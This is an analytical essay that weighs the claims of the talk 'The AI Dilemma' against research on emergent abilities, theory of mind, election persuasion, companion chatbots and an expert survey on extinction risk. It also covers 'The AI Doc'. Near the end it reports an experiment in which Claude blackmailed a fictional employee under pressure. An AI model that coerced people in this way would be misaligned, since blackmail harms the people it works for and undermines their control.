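Much of the talk's alarm came from the claim that large language models gain abilities without warning. Raskin showed charts of models that grew larger but still could not do arithmetic until, "at some point, boom", they could. He said the same had happened with answering questions in Persian, and that nobody knew why.

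The examples match those in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Google, Stanford and elsewhere. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then its score jumped. Google's LaMDA had to reach 68 billion parameters before its score jumped.

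Raskin got one detail wrong when he said developers had trained the models to answer questions only in English. Wei and colleagues describe no such training. In the Persian test, each model received two worked examples in its prompt. The speakers also quoted a sentence about the lack of "compelling explanations" for these abilities and credited it to Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher. Dean was one of the paper's 16 authors, and the same passage includes a partial explanation, that the scoring might hide gradual progress.

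A few weeks after the talk, three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, developed that idea into a direct challenge in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They note that a sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has a probability *p* of getting each digit right, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right is roughly *p*⁵. That is about 3% at *p* = 0.5, 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9. As the model's skill with single digits improves steadily, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

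Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3. The jump became a smooth curve when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and when they used many more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

The dispute continued after their paper. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that partial credit can reward answers that are far off. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. They also describe studies in which jumps remained under smoother measures, but also a survey of thousands of models that found only gradual change.

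A newer explanation may reconcile some of these results. Zhao and colleagues, as described by Berti and colleagues, trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the skill and others failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a chart of one run at each size could show a sudden leap. A 2026 textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested.

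Raskin was reporting a real finding, but he presented one interpretation of it as settled. The claim that "no one can actually predict when" was also too strong. Berti and colleagues describe work showing that a model's error in predicting text is a good guide to when some abilities will appear. But a smooth curve helps with safety only if someone measured the right skill beforehand. Developers can still be surprised by an ability they never tested for, and the speakers were right on that practical point.

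### Theory of mind and chemistry

Raskin said that GPT had developed "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, and that by November 2022 it had almost reached the level of a nine-year-old. He said researchers had discovered this only the month before his talk.

The dates and ages match a paper that Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, posted in February 2023. Kosinski gave language models stories in which a character believes something false, such as that a bag of popcorn contains chocolate because it is labeled "chocolate". The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93% of the tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. Within weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed that small changes to the stories could make the model fail. When the bag was transparent, for instance, the model still answered that the character would believe the label.

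Kosinski later made the test stricter by adding control versions of each story, and published the results in 2024. On the stricter test, the same November 2022 model solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison to a nine-year-old therefore didn't hold for the model Raskin was describing, though he was right that models were improving quickly. He also overstated the original result by calling it a "strategy level", because passing a test about false beliefs doesn't show that a model can plan or deceive like a nine-year-old. Harris built on the comparison when he said that such a child would misbehave as soon as the trainer left the room.

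The speakers claimed that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and that ChatGPT was better at it than many AI systems built for the purpose, but they named no study. Kevin Jablonka and colleagues had reported in February 2023 that GPT-3 could match or beat specialised systems at predicting chemical properties, but only after the researchers had trained it further on chemical data. "Taught themselves" is also misleading, because a language model learns chemistry from what chemists have written. Still, nobody set out to make ChatGPT good at chemistry. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergent" both for sudden jumps in ability and for abilities that developers never explicitly trained, and the chemistry example fits only the second meaning.

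"Research-grade" exaggerated what ChatGPT could do in March 2023, but it held up much better as a forecast. In a 2025 study by Adrian Mirza and colleagues, the best models outscored the participating human chemists on average, although they failed some basic questions and were often overconfident. Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7% on a test of doctoral-level science questions, above human experts. Harris and Raskin also warned that such knowledge could help people cause serious harm. That concern is reasonable, but laboratory work takes materials, equipment and practice as well as the ability to answer questions.

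### The "last human election"

Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election". He expected that people would still run for office, but as figureheads, and that "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Campaigns would use AI to write messages and test them on the whole population, and bots would spend years befriending voters to persuade them.

Taken literally, the prediction is about elections after 2024, and the next American presidential election is in 2028. But there is no good evidence so far that computing power has decided a national election. The talk's narrower warning about cloned voices came true quickly. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

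Experiments give some support to the fear of persuasive chatbots. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved Donald Trump's supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Four points could matter in a close race, but the participants had volunteered to discuss politics with a machine. A real campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation, and its opponents could use chatbots too. The slogan poorly described what AI had done to elections by 2026, but it is still unclear whether the worry behind it is justified.

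### The "race to intimacy"

The prediction closest to the film was that chatbot companies would compete for intimacy with users as social media companies had competed for their attention. Raskin said that whichever chatbot had "that primary intimate relationship in your life" would win. His example was My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had just pinned to the top of users' lists of friends. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old and told it about a planned trip with a much older adult the child had met on Snapchat. My AI's reply was warm and contained no warning.

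This was strong evidence that Snapchat had released the product without adequate safeguards, but weaker evidence of a race to intimacy, since a badly tested homework helper might have failed in the same way. Later events supported the prediction much better. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's design had drawn him into an intense emotional dependence. CHT gave expert support to the case, so it was by then a participant as well as a forecaster. Other families sued Character.AI and OpenAI, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families.

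Regulators responded too. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Snap, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and made money from them. The following month, California passed a law requiring chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

Of the five claims, this one has held up best. Harris and Raskin identified both the commercial incentive and the risk to children before most lawmakers had considered either. However, lawsuits and new rules don't show how common the harm is, and many people use chatbots without becoming attached to them. Harris has also since overstated the explanation. In 2026 he attributed teenage suicides involving chatbots to "just the arms race dynamic", which leaves out individual companies' design choices and other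 factors in the teenagers' lives.

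## Was the same alarm campaign reused for AI, as critics say?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has made the fullest case that Harris and Raskin reused for AI the alarm they had raised over social media. She wrote "The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication", a book about the backlash against technology companies, and publishes the newsletter AI Panic. In April 2023 she compared the talk with the film in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

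In her account, Harris claimed that first social media and then AI had godlike power over people. He portrayed both as monsters, showing social media as three men in a control room in the film and AI as "Gollems" in the talk. He also treated each technology as the proven cause of harms, although those harms have many causes and the research is inconclusive. She called this "Panic-as-a-Business" because she thinks Harris makes his living by frightening people.

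Weiss-Blatt regards both campaigns as moral panics, the term Masnick had used for the alarm over social media. She also calls them criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts and repeats companies' exaggerated claims about the power of their technology. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she explained how this can help the companies. Warnings that Facebook can persuade anyone of anything may convince advertisers that Facebook is worth paying, and warnings that AI could replace humanity may attract investors and staff to OpenAI.

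Other writers noticed the same shift. Steven Levy of Wired published "How to Start an AI Panic" after hearing the talk in March 2023. He agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully, but found it hard to think clearly about something presented as the apocalypse. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) alleged that campaigners against social media were losing attention to AI safety researchers and "hastily adjusted their messaging to compete". Its leading example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in Time that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. But Yudkowsky wrote that article after the open letter of 22 March, and Harris and Raskin had already spoken in San Francisco on 9 March.

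These critics accuse Harris of reusing his rhetoric, making false claims, and being motivated by money, and each accusation needs its own evidence.

### The reused rhetoric

Weiss-Blatt is right that the two campaigns resemble each other, and the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) doesn't hide it. CHT says it "recognized familiar patterns" in AI, such as competitive pressure and business models that exploit human weaknesses, and that the talk connected these patterns to the lessons of social media.

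Some of her parallels are forced, though. To show that the talk gave AI the goal of extinction, she quotes a line about an AI that learns to fish and then fishes "all the fish to extinction", but the line is a joke about a machine overdoing its task. The survey figure on human extinction, which Harris and Raskin used three times, is much better evidence for her point.

Reusing an argument is reasonable if it fits the new case, and someone who exaggerated one danger can still be right about the next. People raised false alarms about bicycles, for example, but cars did turn out to be dangerous. Harris's record matters most when his audience has to take his word, as with the anonymous insiders he said had called him. It matters much less for claims anyone can check, such as those about voice-cloning fraud.

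Harris defends such warnings by arguing that people who can see where a technology is heading can "create guardrails in advance of a catastrophe", as he said in the 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. This is a good reason to warn people early, but not to exaggerate. False alarms do harm too. The Daily Beast gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which it blames for higher carbon emissions.

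Weiss-Blatt also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from deepfakes, bias and poor security. Her objection applies more to some of the people she criticises than to this talk, in which Harris and Raskin also discussed scams, cloned voices and a chatbot's advice to a child.

### Do half of AI researchers fear extinction?

Some of the talk's factual claims have held up better than others. Weiss-Blatt concentrated on the one that opens the Center for Humane Technology's video, that 50% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Harris and Raskin later used the figure in a New York Times article with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%.

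The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Of the 162 people who answered it, 81 said 10% or more.

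Weiss-Blatt called Harris's claim false, partly because 81 people is a small number. AI Impacts put the question to a random subset of respondents, so most of the 738 never saw it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that dividing up the questions lets her team ask more of them without making the survey longer. The Daily Beast's complaint that only 3% of the experts contacted had answered the question "at all" therefore misleads, because it makes it sound as if nearly everyone had refused.

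A random sample of 162 is large enough for a rough estimate. When half of the sample gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about 8 percentage points, so the share among everyone willing to respond was probably between 42% and 58%.

Non-response is a more serious problem, because people decided for themselves whether to take part. Suppose half of all 738 respondents held this view. The true share among those contacted would be about 9% if none of the researchers who didn't reply agreed with them, and about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the estimate depends heavily on who replied.

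Some researchers did decline the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined the 2023 survey after reading it, because many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it, objecting that the survey never specified how extinction would happen.

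Grace replies that the invitations did not mention risk. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. That is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers were quick guesses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Grace further defends the survey by noting that 95% of respondents finished it, but that figure is for 2023. In the 2022 survey, which Harris cited, 73% finished.

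The wording is a problem as well. AI Impacts asked a different random group of 149 people about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances of any kind. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 10% for the question about losing control. This is illogical, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance or to a known tendency to judge a specific scenario more likely than a general one. Harris and Raskin quoted the question with the higher answer, mentioned only extinction, not disempowerment, and didn't say that the question had no time limit.

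AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of both surveys.

| Outcome that respondents assessed | Share saying 10% or more, 2022 | Share saying 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 50% of 162 | 51% of 661 |
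| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind | Median answer 5% (149 people) | 47% of 1,321 |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | 41% of 655 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 48% of 559 | 38% of 2,704 |

A later survey asked four times as many people the question Harris quoted and found almost the same answer, so the objection about sample size no longer holds. Weiss-Blatt had also considered it significant that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both surveys in October 2025. The other wordings, though, gave lower figures, and on the broadest question the share fell by ten points in a year.

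Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers to questions like these. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their estimates of 5% or 10% are still not measurements.

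Harris was therefore roughly right about the people who answered the survey, but wrong to present them as representative of AI researchers in general. The aeroplane comparison was worse, because engineers can test a plane they have built, while these researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. The Daily Beast reported that when the journalist Kara Swisher challenged him on the figure, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." A few weeks later, he built the New York Times article around the same survey.

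Newer surveys don't settle the matter, because they cover different outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. By that lower standard, its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

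Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 survey as the human benchmark. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, a disagreement that Harris's "half of AI researchers" conceals. Kauk also asked 241 language models for an estimate, and their median answer was 10%. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers may partly repeat polls like this one.

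### Who profits?

Weiss-Blatt has some evidence that CHT has a financial interest in alarm about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, gave CHT $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. "The Social Dilemma" had also brought CHT new funding.

Having a financial interest in a warning doesn't prove that money motivates it, however. A foundation worried about extinction will naturally fund people who already share that worry. Harris was warning colleagues about the attention economy while he still worked at Google, before he stood to make money from it. To show that panic is his business, Weiss-Blatt would need evidence that he doubts what he says or changes it to suit donors, and she offers none.

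AI companies face a similar accusation. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that some people called this fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, but pointed out that influential figures such as Geoffrey Hinton had been giving similar estimates for years. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and no longer had a company's product to promote. Telling investors that the company can't yet control what it hopes to build would also be a strange way to market it.

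Weiss-Blatt also objects that AI Impacts' funding came largely from organisations concerned about existential risk. Grace replies that much of the money raised for the survey is used to pay respondents, to encourage people without strong views to take part. The funders' interests may explain why the survey includes questions about extinction, but they don't explain the answers well. AI Impacts publishes the answers in anonymised form, and Weiss-Blatt analysed them herself.

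The critics also have connections. To rebut warnings about AI, Weiss-Blatt quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and another Meta employee. Meta was developing AI and had been a main target of "The Social Dilemma". Masnick, who founded Techdirt, joined the board of the social network Bluesky in 2024. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that wants fewer obstacles to new technology, published *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which cites Weiss-Blatt's work. These connections don't make the critics wrong, but if funding and affiliations are reasons to doubt Harris and Grace, they are also reasons to doubt the critics.

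### "The AI Doc"

The latest use of the model is "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and was on Netflix by September. In the film, Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and asks people who work in AI what sort of world his child will grow up in. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped it would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI".

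The producers of *The AI Doc* say that Harris approached them about generative AI after ChatGPT came out, and that they chose the subject after watching "The AI Dilemma". Weiss-Blatt cites their account in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. Harris told Sam Harris that "The Day After" had inspired the project. The film ends with his call to action and a QR code. According to Weiss-Blatt, the code leads to a site that invites viewers to join CHT's movement and offers material from the Future of Life Institute. This is the clearest evidence that one campaign has moved from social media to AI, and CHT has conducted it openly.

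Weiss-Blatt mainly accuses the film of false balance, presenting two positions as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. She objects that it places Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction, beside the pioneering computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He did write one, but he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on AI risk for more than two decades. One Techdirt reader who thinks Yudkowsky is "crazy" still called the description unjustifiable.

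The complaint of false balance fits AI risk badly because the researchers themselves disagree so widely. It is fair when a programme pairs a climate scientist with someone who denies that the planet is warming. Roher's range of interviewees is an even better answer to the complaint, since he spoke to optimists such as Peter Diamandis, critics of present-day AI such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

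Reviewers generally praised that access, but their usual complaint was that Roher hardly challenged anybody. One called the film "toothless", and another thought the first half, with its unchallenged extremes of hope and doom, resembled "an overlong advertisement for the technology". This criticism is stronger than the charge of false balance because it applies whichever side is right.

Weiss-Blatt gives examples of answers that Roher did not challenge. In one, Roher asks whether anyone taught Anthropic's model Claude to blackmail a fictional employee in an experiment, and Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher connected with CHT, answers that it learned to do so "on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure to get that result. Viewers should have been told this, but Ladish was right that nobody had trained the model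 to blackmail people.

She is less convincing when she disputes the claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. She replies that consumer protection, employment, privacy and other laws already cover AI. As Techdirt's readers pointed out, most of those laws cover sandwich shops too, and the shops also have to follow food safety rules.

Weiss-Blatt also treats Harris unfairly. In the film, he is visibly moved when Roher hopes AI might help treat his father's cancer. She contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which Harris, whose mother died of cancer, said he would not accept a cure for her if developing it meant the whole world went extinct a year later. Almost anyone would refuse that bargain. When Swisher compared it to a dinner party question, Harris answered, "But it's real." That answer does deserve criticism, because nobody has shown that curing cancer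 requires an AI that would destroy humanity.

Opinion polls can't yet show whether "The AI Doc" changed anyone's mind. The Annenberg surveys of February to March and June to July 2026 were taken before and after its cinema release, but much else happened in between. The Forecasting Research Institute notes, for instance, that on 12 June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. A documentary in cinemas also reaches a small part of the population, so even a large effect on its audience would barely change a national figure. If most viewers see "The AI Doc" on Netflix, as they did "The Social Dilemma", most will have watched it after the second survey.

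Like the audience of "The Social Dilemma", the film's audience may have been more worried than most people to begin with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes people who chose to attend an event on AI existential risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%.
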